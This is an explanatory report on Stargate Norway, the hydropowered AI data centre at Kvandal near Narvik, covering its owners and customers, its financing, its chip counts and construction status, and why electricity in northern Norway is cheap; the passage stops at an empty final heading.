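# Stargate Norway and AI data centres built in allied countries for their electricity

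## Why AI developers look to allied countries for electricity

Stargate Norway is a hydropowered data centre project at Kvandal, just outside Narvik in northern Norway. Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips, announced it on 31 July 2025 with Aker, a Norwegian industrial investor, and OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT (Nscale, 2025). OpenAI was to be the first customer, but it never signed a contract, and Microsoft took the capacity in April 2026.

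Stargate Norway is one of a wider group of large data centres for American AI companies in parts of allied countries that are supposed to have spare electricity. An allied host is a country with independent courts and a defence or intelligence alliance with the United States, which in practice means the Nordic states, Britain and Canada. The alternative is an autocratic host, where neither independent courts nor competitive elections bind the rulers. For AI, that mainly means the Gulf monarchies. Both kinds of host are competing for frontier compute, the large clusters of AI chips that train or run the most capable models.

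### What an AI data centre needs

An AI data centre houses specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), along with the equipment to power and cool them and the fibre-optic cable that carries data in and out. It uses more power in the same space than older data centres do. According to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), a single server rack the size of a large refrigerator could by 2027 draw as much power at its peak as 65 households and give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. A data centre's power demand can also swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, so these sites increasingly need batteries.

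Cooling uses part of a data centre's electricity. Engineers track this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computing equipment. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) gives a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large sites and 1.5 to 1.7 for older ones. On a 100-megawatt connection, a PUE of 1.2 leaves about 83 megawatts for the computers and a PUE of 1.6 leaves about 63. Cold outside air lowers PUE, and an owner cannot move a site once it is built, so an Arctic location is an advantage. The advantage is limited, because going from 1.2 to 1.1 frees less than eight megawatts on the same connection.

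A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which a site uses electricity, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy, the amount used over a period. A site drawing 1 GW for 1,000 hours uses 1 TWh. A year has 8,760 hours, so the 230 MW that Nscale and Aker planned for Narvik would use about 2 TWh a year at full load. OpenAI's flagship campus in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 GW at its peak, according to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026), and would use 10.5 TWh if it ran at that level all year. The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030.

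A region can produce many more terawatt-hours a year than its inhabitants use and still lack the lines and transformers to deliver another 200 MW to a particular site.

Where a data centre can go also depends on whether its chips train models or run them. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, by passing enormous amounts of data through thousands of chips. The chips constantly exchange results, so they normally sit close together, and a large run lasts weeks or months. During training, no one is waiting for a reply, so the site can be far from users. Running a finished model, called inference, means answering requests. Each request uses only a small part of a cluster, so a company can spread the work over many sites, but distance adds delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond, so a data centre 2,000 kilometres away adds about 20 milliseconds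 to a round trip. That delay hardly matters for a chatbot that takes seconds to compose an answer.

Inference now uses more energy than training, a shift the IEA calls decisive. The IEA also notes that AI agents, which work through many steps on their own, can run continuously with nobody waiting for them. This favours remote sites with fibre connections. China is taking a similar approach with its "East Data, West Compute" initiative, which moves computing from the crowded east of the country to the energy-rich west and has required a large upgrade of the fibre network.

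### The queue at home

Gillett argues that the United States has enough energy for its data centres, and that the bottleneck is getting grid connections for them and for the new power plants that would supply them. Before a large customer can connect, the grid operator has to study how the new load would change power flows and which lines or substations need upgrading. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a presentation from the federally funded Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, lists the steps in order as inquiry, formal request, studies, connection agreement, construction and service.

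*Large Load Reform*, a July 2026 analysis by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the wait for electricity at up to seven years for new data centres and other large facilities in the slowest regions. A five-year median also circulates, but it comes from research on power plants that came online in 2025, not on data centres (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). Data centre developers typically ask for electricity within two years. An insurance executive whom Osmonbekov interviewed expects 50 to 60 per cent of projects to miss their one-to-two-year target.

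Texas shows how fast the grid queue, the list of projects waiting for connection capacity, can grow. According to the IEA, large customers there were requesting 63 GW in December 2024 and over 230 GW in January 2026. The state's grid has never served more than 85 GW. Most of the projects in the queue will probably never be built, but engineers still have to spend time studying the requests. Kahrl and Frick's remedies include checks for duplicate requests.

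Developers have good reason to pay extra for electricity that comes early, because the equipment it powers is so expensive. The IEA puts the capital cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, chips included. One kilowatt running all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, so even a very large discount of five US cents per kilowatt-hour would save about $440 a year, or roughly one per cent of the capital cost. A year's delay postpones the income from the whole investment.

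Needing electricity is not in itself a reason for AI developers to go abroad, because long waits for a grid connection are not limited to the United States. The same IEA report finds waits of five to ten years in many jurisdictions. Developers also face some shortages wherever they build. Transformers take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines around five, and the shortage of high-end memory chips could last at least until late 2027.

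Developers also have ways to get electricity faster in the United States. Some American grid operators offer faster connections to customers who agree to cut their use when the grid is strained. A Princeton study reported in Energy Connects' *Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says* (2025) found that data centres with their own turbines, solar panels or batteries could in some cases connect up to five years sooner. Other developers plan to run on their own gas plants. But the IEA calculates that they must install 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than they need, and only about a fifth of the projects it tracks by satellite had started clearing land or building. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the wholesale electricity market, ordered six grid operators to show that their rules connect large customers quickly. Majkut and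 colleagues expect years of piecemeal reform to follow.

So a site in Norway or Canada should be compared with the best of these American shortcuts, not with the seven-year queue, which is much easier to beat.

### Stargate and OpenAI for Countries

Stargate is a joint venture that OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the American software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced in January 2025, with a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) extended the idea to other countries with a programme named OpenAI for Countries. It offered to help governments build data centres on their own territory, supply a version of ChatGPT adapted to each country, and raise a start-up fund with them. Partner countries would also invest in Stargate. The first phase was to include ten projects. The US government is involved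 because, as Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) points out, it controls exports of the technology. The United Arab Emirates became the first partner, Norway was the first European site, and Britain followed in September 2025. The programme has since expanded to other kinds of deals. Under an agreement of November 2026 with Chile, OpenAI will help train civil servants and support start-ups. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, reports that the deal is non-binding and sets no investment.

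When OpenAI launched the programme, it talked about data sovereignty, local industry and "democratic AI", meaning AI that respects democratic principles and offers an alternative to authoritarian versions. It did not mention electricity. *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) likewise presents the British project as local computing power for uses "where jurisdiction matters". OpenAI put cheap, clean energy at the front of its pitch only in Norway. The developer of such a project may therefore want power, while the host government wants sovereign compute, a loose term for computing capacity that is said to be under the country's own control. A small data centre running on expensive electricity could provide sovereign compute without giving the developer the power it wants.

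OpenAI has also set a limit on its use of foreign sites. Its security statement for the programme includes the principle of keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America, and adds that some advanced models may carry risks that rule out certain deployment environments. These principles imply that the foreign sites were never meant to replace the American ones.

### Two claims to test

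The argument for allied hosts combines two claims, and they need separate evidence.

AI developers look to allied countries for two reasons, electricity and security. These countries offer electricity that is cheaper, available sooner or available in larger amounts than a developer can get at home. The worry about autocracies is that the ruler could seize the site, force staff to hand over model weights or use the data centre as leverage against its American customer, and no court would stop him. In an allied country, independent courts and a shared alliance are supposed to remove those risks.

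OpenAI's programme doesn't depend on the second claim. Its first partnership was with an autocratic host, and *Introducing Stargate UAE* used the same language of democratic values. The argument that Narvik is a safer place than Abu Dhabi for frontier compute therefore needs separate support. It also has an obvious gap, because courts offer little protection against espionage or missile attacks. Attackers have already targeted data centres in conflict zones, and the IEA thinks the conflict in the Middle East could influence where companies build new ones.

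The first claim needs breaking up further, because "better power" can mean three different things:

- **Price** is what the site pays for each unit of electricity, including the charge for using the grid.
- **Speed** is the time to power, from choosing a site to receiving the electricity it needs.
- **Quantity** is how many megawatts one site can draw, and whether it can count on them around the clock.

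A site can have one of these without the others, and developers often give up some of one to get more of another. A company that builds its own gas plant hopes to get electricity sooner, but has to buy extra turbines. One that accepts an interruptible connection also gets electricity sooner, but is less certain how much it will get.

Nscale described Narvik's advantage as mainly price, citing abundant hydropower, low local demand and limited transmission capacity. Limited transmission helps keep the electricity cheap because much of it can't be sent elsewhere. These factors don't show how soon a new customer can connect. The planned 230 MW and the hoped-for extension of 290 MW add up to 520 MW, less than half of Abilene's expected peak. That would be plenty for running models, but training the largest ones requires the chips to be in one place, so the amount of power available at a single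 site may matter more than a lower price.

### Who does what in a project

Several parties have to agree before a data centre is built, though announcements tend to lead with one famous name. A landowner sells or leases the plot. A builder puts up the halls and an operator runs them. The chip owner buys the processors, usually the largest item in the budget. A chip owner whose main business is renting out processors, such as Nscale, is called a neocloud. The offtaker is the customer that commits to buy the computing capacity.

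A power seller supplies the electricity, often through a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract on agreed price terms. The grid operator runs the network and decides whether and when the site may connect, so a developer can have a good contract with a hydropower producer and still have to wait in the grid operator's queue. Finally, the host government issues permits, sets taxes and makes the laws that apply to everyone in the data centre. This complicates the second claim. OpenAI says that nobody gets access to its models without its direct approval, but a foreign data centre may have a local owner and local staff, and fall under the local police.

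One company often fills several of these roles. At Narvik, Nscale was to design and build the site and own it in equal shares with Aker. OpenAI's part was smaller than the Stargate name suggests, and the wording used in Norway and Britain did not oblige it to buy any computing capacity. In the Norwegian launch announcement, OpenAI "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", and in Britain it promised to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs at first.

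Osmonbekov reports that American utilities now want more money from data centre developers because they fear having to pay for new power plants and lines if a project falls through. Kahrl and Frick list upfront payments, exit fees, minimum charges and collateral among the usual protections. A developer without a signed customer has to risk its own money, because it has no contract to borrow against. Nscale and Aker committed about $1 billion to a first phase of 20 MW, or $50,000 per kilowatt, and left the larger phases until they had customer contracts.

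## The Narvik campus: owners, customers, chips and money

When Nscale, Aker and OpenAI launched Stargate Norway in July 2025, they set a target of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs at Kvandal by the end of 2026, but nobody had ordered any of the GPUs. Only the 20 MW first phase had funding, about a quarter of it equity, although Nscale thought the site could grow tenfold.

On launch day, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Launches Stargate in Europe With Norwegian Deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI had agreed to be an anchor customer. OpenAI's own *Introducing Stargate Norway* made no such commitment, though it mentioned an option to take more capacity later.

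The campus is also older than the Stargate name. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway*, an entry in a directory of AI data centres that draws on satellite images, dates the start of land clearing to July 2023 or earlier. Construction of the first building began around the time Stargate Norway was launched. Others had been preparing the site for two years before OpenAI added its brand, which helps explain why work continued without OpenAI.

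### One contract and one letter of intent

Microsoft was the first customer to sign. On 17 September 2025, seven weeks after the launch, Aker (2025) announced a binding five-year agreement, worth about $6.2 billion, to supply Microsoft with computing capacity in stages from 2026. The partners planned to use income from the contract to help pay for construction.

OpenAI signed only a letter of intent, which records a deal that two sides hope to make but usually doesn't bind them to it. According to *Aker ASA posts strong Q3 results, expands AI and real estate investments*, the letter covered about 10,000 GPUs. By then, the joint venture had secured 230 MW of grid capacity and reserved part of it for OpenAI and Microsoft, which together expected more than 62,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. Subtracting OpenAI's 10,000 leaves about 52,000 for Microsoft, and Sacra, which researches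 private companies, gives the same number for Microsoft's Norwegian contract.

Microsoft's $6.2 billion contract works out to about $119,000 for each of the 52,000 chips over five years, or about $2.70 per chip per hour.

OpenAI's share was small by comparison. Under the original plan, 100,000 chips would use 230 MW, or 2.3 kW each. At that rate, 10,000 chips would use 23 MW, about the capacity of the 20 MW first phase and a tenth of the power planned for the OpenAI-branded campus.

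Aker nevertheless presented the two customers as equals. Later that September, Aker (2025) named OpenAI and Microsoft, in that order, as the joint venture's first customers. In October, Aker (2025) again listed Stargate Norway beside the Microsoft agreement as proof of commercial demand. An investor who read only these announcements could easily have missed that just one customer had a binding contract.

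### Aker swaps its half of the site for shares

The joint venture, Aker Nscale, began on 13 October 2025, with Aker contributing all its sites around Narvik, and lasted less than six months. By that date Aker had also bought 9.3 per cent of Nscale itself for $285 million, partly in cash and partly in Narvik land.

In March 2026 Aker gave up its direct stake in the data centre by transferring its half of the joint venture to Nscale. It also put in $350 million in cash and received extra shares due under an earlier agreement (Aker, 2026). Aker (2026) reported on 27 March that the exchange was complete and that it held about 23.9 per cent of Nscale on a fully diluted basis, which counts all the shares the company may still have to issue. The funding round valued Nscale at $14.6 billion, so the stake was worth about $3.5 billion on paper. The stake fell to 22.8 per cent within weeks.

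Nscale, which has its headquarters in London, owns the whole of the Narvik venture. Aker is Nscale's largest shareholder, with less than a quarter of the company on a fully diluted basis, and Aker's chief executive is vice chair of Nscale's board. Norwegian journalists sometimes overstate Aker's role by describing Nscale as owned by Aker, or as dominated by Aker's chairman, Kjell Inge Røkke.

Norwegian owners have a more direct part in running the buildings. In July 2026 Nscale set up an operating company, Nordscale, with the regional energy group Nordkraft, taking 51 per cent and leaving Nordkraft with 49 per cent (Nscale, 2026). Nordkraft, which owns the region's power grid, belongs to local municipalities and the Swedish energy company Jämtkraft. Nordscale will manage the facilities, including the halls that house Microsoft's computing capacity, and hire technical staff in Narvik. It is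 only an operator, so Nordkraft's stake gives it no share of the campus itself.

### Microsoft takes the rest

On 14 April 2026 Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft had ordered more than 30,000 additional GPUs for Narvik, for delivery in 2027. These were Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. A day later Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had held talks about capacity at the campus without reaching an agreement.

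Aker (2026) confirmed in its first-quarter results that the new Microsoft contract replaced the letter of intent with OpenAI. In the accompanying presentation, Aker told investors that the initial 230 MW was now "fully contracted".

Microsoft's new order was for three times as many chips as OpenAI's letter of intent, and Rubin chips need more power each. OpenAI's talks may have expanded to cover more capacity since the autumn, however. Quartz (2026) cites a source who told CNBC that OpenAI had wanted to lease about half the campus, which would be 115 MW.

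OpenAI presented the outcome as a change of supplier. Its spokesperson told ITPro (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*) that the company was going ahead with its plans in Norway and would work with Microsoft to get computing capacity there. According to heise's *Microsoft takes over OpenAI data center in Norway*, OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it was still examining an agreement on Norwegian capacity. OpenAI's models could therefore still run on chips in Narvik, but OpenAI would be Microsoft's customer and have no contract of its own with Nscale.

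OpenAI has given no clear reason for dropping the deal. A week earlier it had paused its British project, blaming energy prices and regulation, but it declined to tell ITPro whether either had mattered in Norway. Energy prices are a poor explanation, since they are much lower in the Nordic countries and Microsoft was willing to sign for the same site. According to heise, Bloomberg suspects that OpenAI had become more careful as the cost of its server farms rose. That fits the facts better, but it is still a guess. Cheap hydropower, a cold climate and a building already under construction weren't enough to get OpenAI to sign.

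Norway also lost prospective benefits in the exchange. In 2025 the partners had talked about sovereign compute for Europe, priority access for Norwegian start-ups and researchers, and surplus capacity for users across northern Europe. Nscale's April 2026 announcement included none of these. If Microsoft has contracted for all 230 MW, only Microsoft can offer surplus capacity to others.

Some Norwegian reports are out of date about the customer at Kvandal. On 2 September 2026, almost five months after Microsoft's second order, Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, still described OpenAI as the customer. A report from the autumn of 2025 could fairly call OpenAI a prospective customer, but that description was out of date after April 2026.

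### Contracted, financed and under construction

Nscale could borrow because Microsoft had signed up for the whole campus. In May 2026 Nscale (2026) announced that five lenders had committed $790 million to the Narvik data centre. Four are commercial banks (ABN AMRO, DNB, Nordea and SEB) and the fifth is Eksfin, the Norwegian state's export finance agency, so Norwegian taxpayers bear some of the risk.

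Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale's US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026) describes the financing for a 108 MW data centre as a $725 million term loan and a $65 million revolving facility, which Nscale can draw, repay and draw again. The debt is senior and secured, so these lenders come ahead of others and can claim the assets pledged to them if Nscale doesn't pay.

The agreement also has an accordion, a provision that allows borrowing to increase by up to $790 million to pay for a further 115 MW. The lenders have not committed to this part, so Nscale would have to persuade them or find others.

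The $790 million loan would cover only a small part of the cost if it has to pay for chips. It comes to about $7,300 per kilowatt, while Nscale and Aker budgeted $50,000 per kilowatt for their first phase. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the first two buildings, chips included, at $3.5 billion, more than four times the loan, so Nscale has to find the rest elsewhere. It arranged a separate $1.4 billion loan in February 2026, and Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV* reports a $900 million revolving facility in July, but that facility also has to support expansion in the United States, Europe and Asia.

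The building contracts cover 100 MW, slightly less than the 108 MW covered by the loan. The Norwegian construction company Hent first won a contract for one 25 MW building. Fenstad reports that Hent has since signed for two more, totalling 75 MW, and should finish in 2027. The two figures probably describe much the same project, with one rounded or leaving out some of the cooling load.

Hent's contracts are harder to match to the satellite images. Epoch AI could already see cooling equipment going onto three buildings in May 2026, more than three months before news of the two extra buildings. Either the contracts formalised work already under way, or Hent is putting up buildings beyond those in the images.

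By the autumn of 2026, Microsoft had contracted for all 230 MW, lenders had committed to finance 108 MW of it, and Hent had contracts to build 100 MW. The energy regulator, NVE, warned Nscale of a fine for starting construction without a required analysis of waste heat, as Teknisk Ukeblad reported in *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026).

### How many chips fit into 230 MW

At least three chip counts for Narvik are in circulation. The target of 100,000 dates from July 2025 and did not specify a model. The figure of 62,000 combines Microsoft's first contract, for 52,000 chips, with OpenAI's letter of intent for 10,000. Replacing OpenAI's 10,000 with Microsoft's 30,000 Rubin chips gives about 82,000, the best estimate of what Nscale now has to deliver if Microsoft's first order is unchanged.

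Dividing power by the number of chips shows which combinations of the two are plausible. Each result covers a GPU and its share of the ordinary processors, networking and cooling.

| Combination | Power | Chips | Power per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of July 2025 | 230 MW | 100,000 | 2.3 kW |
| Both Microsoft orders | 230 MW | 82,000 | 2.8 kW |
| First loan, if it houses the Blackwell chips | 108 MW | 52,000 | 2.1 kW |
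| Second loan, if it houses the Rubin chips | 115 MW | 30,000 | 3.8 kW |
| First loan, if it houses the Rubin chips | 108 MW | 30,000 | 3.6 kW |
| Second loan, if it houses the Blackwell chips | 115 MW | 52,000 | 2.2 kW |

The two loans together would cover 223 MW, close to the campus's 230 MW, which suggests that each loan corresponds to one half of the campus. The optional loan's 115 MW also matches the half that OpenAI reportedly wanted.

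The arithmetic fits equally well whether the first loan pays for Microsoft's first order or its second, but there are some hints that the Rubin chips will be installed first. Latham & Watkins describe the 108 MW data centre as designed for next-generation GPUs. Epoch AI expects the first two buildings to have 92 MW of power for computing equipment and to hold the equivalent of 265,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common measure. Spread over 30,000 chips, that is nearly nine H100s each, which Rubin chips can reach but Blackwell chips can't.

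Epoch AI's figure of 92 MW is also consistent with the loan. Dividing 108 by 92 gives a PUE of 1.17, which is within the range that the IEA reports for the best large sites.

Newer chips use more electricity each, so fewer fit on the same grid connection, but each does much more work. The fall from 100,000 chips to 82,000 therefore does not mean that Microsoft will get less computing than the partners planned in 2025. Megawatts are a steadier measure of the campus than chip counts, and the planned 230 MW has not changed since the launch.

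### What was running in December 2026

The Narvik campus is probably not operating yet. In the latest satellite image that Epoch AI describes, from 5 July 2026, the cooling equipment on the first building looked complete, but workers were still installing its backup generators and construction equipment stood all over the site. Epoch AI concluded that no building was in operation. Its directory entry, last updated in August, lists the current computing power as zero.

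Epoch AI expected the first two buildings to be fully operational by the end of December, but Norwegian sources point to a later date. According to a photo caption in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026), the first Narvik data centre will be ready in 2027. Digi.no's *Ja til sjøvannskjøling av datasenter i Bjerkvik* also gives 2027 as the start of production, and it includes a practical reason to doubt an earlier start. The data centre needs a plant to pump cold seawater up from the fjord and return it warm, and when the article appeared the municipal council had only just agreed to let Nscale study the idea. Hent's completion date and Nscale's delivery date for the Rubin chips are also in 2027.

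Nscale's revenue supports the later date. Microsoft's first Narvik contract should bring in about $1.24 billion a year once all the chips are running, or $930 million over nine months. Nscale expected revenue of only $307.5 million from all its sites in the first nine months of 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*, so the contract can't have been close to fully delivered by the end of September. The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* puts the number of chips running across the whole company in August at about 25,000, less than half of Microsoft's first Narvik order.

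Engineers may still have switched on some equipment by early December, since companies test a data centre for weeks before handing it over, but neither Nscale nor Microsoft appears to have announced a start. The partners have almost certainly missed their target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026, and the first deliveries to Microsoft, promised for 2026, will probably slip into 2027.

### Can Nscale pay for it?

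The Narvik campus now depends on the finances of one company, Nscale. Nscale wants to list in New York, and on 18 September 2026 it filed a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). US law requires this disclosure document before a company sells shares to the public.

Rijo (2026), in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, reports that Nscale had revenue of $140.6 million and a net loss of $1.02 billion in the first half of the year. The direct cost of providing its service was $189.6 million, which exceeded revenue even excluding depreciation of its chips and buildings. By the end of September, the loss for the year had reached $1.69 billion.

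Nscale's total debt rose even faster, from $137.4 million on 30 June to $5.5 billion on 30 September, according to an amended filing of 12 November reported by Dina. The June figure is far below the $790 million that lenders had committed to Narvik in May, so Nscale had drawn little if any of that loan by then. In September, Nscale agreed more than $3 billion of convertible financing, debt that can turn into shares, which may account for part of the increase. Nvidia committed $2 billion of it.

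Nvidia therefore supplies the chips, owns part of the company that buys them and helps finance it. Even so, Nscale warned investors that Nvidia has no obligation to give it priority or a good price. Nvidia will also be unable to vote as a shareholder, because it alone will hold a class of non-voting shares.

Despite its losses, Nscale has a large order book, with $103.4 billion of active and contracted customer commitments at the end of August. Microsoft and Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, account for up to $88.4 billion of this, about 85 per cent. Anthropic's agreements are worth up to $44.6 billion, which leaves up to $43.8 billion for Microsoft. Very little of the order book has started to produce income. In November, Nscale classed about $6.4 billion of its $105.8 billion in contracts as active.

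Microsoft's large role is mostly good for Narvik, because it is one of the few companies that could easily pay for the whole campus and the first contract binds it for five years. The bigger risk is that Nscale may not be able to raise the money to deliver. The first Narvik contract, worth $6.2 billion, is only about six per cent of Nscale's order book, so the second half of the campus has to compete for capital with much larger projects in the United States. One of them, in West Virginia, is meant to supply Anthropic and had no committed financing when Nscale filed in September.

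Microsoft has also started to turn Nscale down elsewhere. In October 2026 it withdrew from Nscale's first British data centre, at Loughton, because the electricity would arrive too late. In November it declined an option at Nscale's Texas data centre that was worth tens of billions of dollars and would have more than doubled an existing contract (Seglsten, 2026, *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*, citing the Financial Times). Neither decision changed Microsoft's orders at Narvik. The contracts there cover the initial 230 MW, and the further 290 MW that the partners hoped for in 2025 still appears to have no customer.

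## Why power is cheap in northern Norway and what that is worth

Northern Norway had the lowest average electricity price in Europe in 2025. Wholesale electricity there cost 10 øre (0.10 kroner) per kilowatt-hour, according to *Status og utvikling i kraftsystemet 2025-2030* (2026), a review of the Norwegian power system by the energy regulator, NVE. The south paid between 55 and 77 øre. At a round exchange rate of ten kroner to the dollar, one øre per kilowatt-hour equals one dollar per megawatt-hour, so the north paid about $10 per megawatt-hour.

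Norway has five bidding zones, each with a single wholesale electricity price. Narvik is in NO4, which covers the north. The average 2025 price in NO2, in the southwest, was more than seven times the price in NO4. Statistics Norway's *Lowest electricity price since 2020* links this to NO2's strong connections to expensive markets abroad and to the limited capacity to send northern electricity south.

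### Full reservoirs and crowded lines

Hydropower supplied about 144 of the 161 TWh that Norway generated in 2025. A company with a reservoir pays almost nothing to run its turbines. Its main cost is the income it could have earned by using the same water later, when the price may be higher. When reservoirs are low, owners hold out for a high price and Norway imports more electricity. When reservoirs are nearly full, owners have little reason to wait, because water from the next heavy rain may spill past the power station unused. NVE reports that reservoirs in the middle and north of the country stayed high throughout 2025 and that some of the water bypassed the turbines.

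The north also has few customers for its electricity. In the second quarter of 2026, NO4 generated 6.2 TWh and used 4.6 TWh, according to NVE's quarterly market review, *Kraftsituasjonen andre kvartal 2026* (2026). The remaining 1.6 TWh had to leave through middle Norway or northern Sweden.

A market algorithm sets electricity prices for most of Europe at once, matching offers and bids for every quarter of an hour within the limits of what the transmission lines can carry. While the lines out of a cheap zone have room, buyers elsewhere buy its electricity and the prices move together. Once the lines are full, producers in the cheap zone can sell more electricity only to local customers, and the local price falls.

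Northern Norway also has to share its export lines with northern Sweden, which has its own hydropower and many wind farms. In windy weather, Swedish turbines use much of the lines' capacity. Norwegian reservoir owners can save their water for a calmer week, but the price of their power falls very low in the meantime.

A week of maintenance in August 2026 reduced transmission capacity from NO4 to middle Norway and, for several days, took out 600 of the 1,000 MW that can normally flow from NO4 to Sweden's northernmost zone. According to NVE's *Kraftsituasjonen veke 35* (2026), the average price in NO4 fell from 41 øre to 12 øre in a week, while middle Norway's rose from 112 to 139 øre, partly because of weak winds there. The price in NO4 fell because less hydropower could leave the zone, not because it had become cheaper to produce.

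The large price gap between Nordic zones is fairly new. Between 2015 and 2021, the cheapest and most expensive zones differed by an average of €8 per megawatt-hour, according to the *Nordic Energy Markets Insights Report* (2026). Over the three years before the report, the difference between NO4 and western Denmark averaged €58. A developer who chooses a site for its low power price is therefore relying on a gap that has existed for only a few years.

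### Prices in the north, the south and abroad

The prices below are wholesale averages in øre per kilowatt-hour, from NVE's *Kraftsituasjonen fjerde kvartal 2025* and the two 2026 reviews. The bottom row is the simple average of the four quarters from July 2025 to June 2026.

| Period | Northern Norway (NO4) | Southwestern Norway (NO2) | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 10.6 | 62.8 | 120.7 | 127.1 |
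| April–June 2025 | 4.9 | 68.2 | 81.6 | 98.6 |
| July–September 2025 | 3.5 | 79.1 | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| October–December 2025 | 24.1 | 81.9 | 109.5 | 99.8 |
| January–March 2026 | 65.3 | 117.7 | 116.4 | 117.5 |
| April–June 2026 | 27.4 | 105.8 | 104.4 | 121.3 |
| 24–30 August 2026 | 11.9 | 145.0 | 135.0 | 171.8 |
| Year to June 2026 | 30.1 | 96.1 | 107.0 | 109.3 |

In the first quarter of 2025, power prices averaged 8 øre in NO4 and 64 to 78 øre in the southern zones, according to NVE's *Kraftsituasjonen første kvartal 2025* (2025).

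NO4 was the cheapest place in every row, but its price rose nearly nineteenfold between the summer of 2025 and the following winter. NVE attributes the first part of the increase to a few weeks in November and December when cold weather raised demand, the wind was weak, and maintenance and river ice reduced hydropower capacity across the northern Nordic region. Cold weather probably had a similar effect in the new year, since Norway's hourly electricity use reached a record on 7 January. The price-tracking page *Electricity prices Senja NO4* on euenergy.live gives averages of 77 øre for January and 94 øre for February, the latter higher than the southwest's price in any quarter of 2025.

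By autumn, power was cheap again in the north but not in the rest of the country. *Norgespris tar prissmellen til tross for stramt kraftmarked* (Holth, 2026) reported that southern prices averaged 135 to 150 øre in October 2026. Southwestern reservoirs were very low after a dry year, and the European gas price was more than three times its level before the American attack on Iran. In the north, the average price on 5 October was 12.6 øre, according to ABC Nyheter's *Nord-Norge* (2026). War and drought therefore widened Narvik's price advantage over the south and the continent, at least for the moment.

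### From the wholesale price to the bill

A data centre also pays to use the grid, and usually pays tax on electricity. Statistics Norway counts these separately from the price of the electricity itself, with grid rent going to the local grid company. A large site should pay less per kilowatt-hour for the grid than a household, because it connects at high voltage and uses electricity evenly through the day. But grid rent and tax are added to the wholesale price, so halving that price would cut Nscale's bill by less than half.

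The general electricity tax for 2026 is 7.1 øre per kilowatt-hour. If Nscale pays that rate, the tax alone would add about 70 per cent to a wholesale price of 10 øre. According to Statistics Norway, the exemption from the tax covers only Finnmark and parts of Troms, although some descriptions of NO4 treat the whole zone as exempt. Narvik is in Nordland county, outside the exempt area.

In May 2026 Nscale also signed a power purchase agreement for 2027 to 2031 with Vattenfall, Sweden's state-owned energy company. It covers what Vattenfall calls a significant part of the electricity for the campus's first phase, which here seems to mean the whole 230 MW. The companies' announcement included no price, and *Nscale and Vattenfall Finalize PPA to Power Kvandal Facility in Norway* (Oladimeji, 2026) notes that they did not disclose the exact capacity.

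A typical agreement of this kind fixes the price or limits how far it can move. Nscale would avoid the highest prices of a winter like the one in early 2026, but miss the full benefit of a summer at 3.5 øre. Vattenfall has little reason to sell five years of electricity at the record low prices of 2025, so Nscale is probably paying more than 10 øre. In return, it gets a more predictable bill for about the length of Microsoft's first five-year contract. That matters to Nscale's lenders, who want to know that the rent will cover the running costs.

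Nscale's campus will draw electricity from the same lines as its neighbours rather than from its own supply, and the contract with Vattenfall can't increase the capacity of those lines.

### What cold air and seawater save

Nscale planned from the start to cool its chips directly with liquid in a closed loop. The liquid carries heat away from the chips, and the site must then release that heat into the air or water outside. Cold air makes this easy for most of the year, so the site needs little of the refrigeration equipment that uses so much electricity in hotter places.

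The first half of the campus should have about 92 MW of computing equipment on a 108 MW supply, a PUE of 1.17. That saves only about 2 MW compared with a modern site at 1.2. An older site with a PUE of 1.5 would need 138 MW for the same computers, but Narvik is competing with other new data centres.

*Nscale vil kjøle ned datasenteret i Narvik med sjøvann* (Seglsten, 2026) reports that Nscale believes the seawater plant it is studying at Bjerkvik could cut electricity use considerably. If seawater cooling lowered the PUE to 1.1, the same computers would need 101 MW, about 7 MW less. At NO4's average price for the year to June 2026, the electricity saved would cost less than $2 million a year.

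The 7 MW could be worth much more if Nscale used it to run additional chips. Microsoft's first contract brings in $1.24 billion a year. If that contract uses 108 MW, each megawatt earns about $11.5 million a year, and 7 MW would earn about $80 million. Nscale would first have to spend roughly $300 million on chips and buildings, and find a customer. Still, better cooling is worth far more for fitting more computers onto a limited grid connection than for reducing the electricity bill, especially where electricity is so cheap.

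### How long the surplus could last

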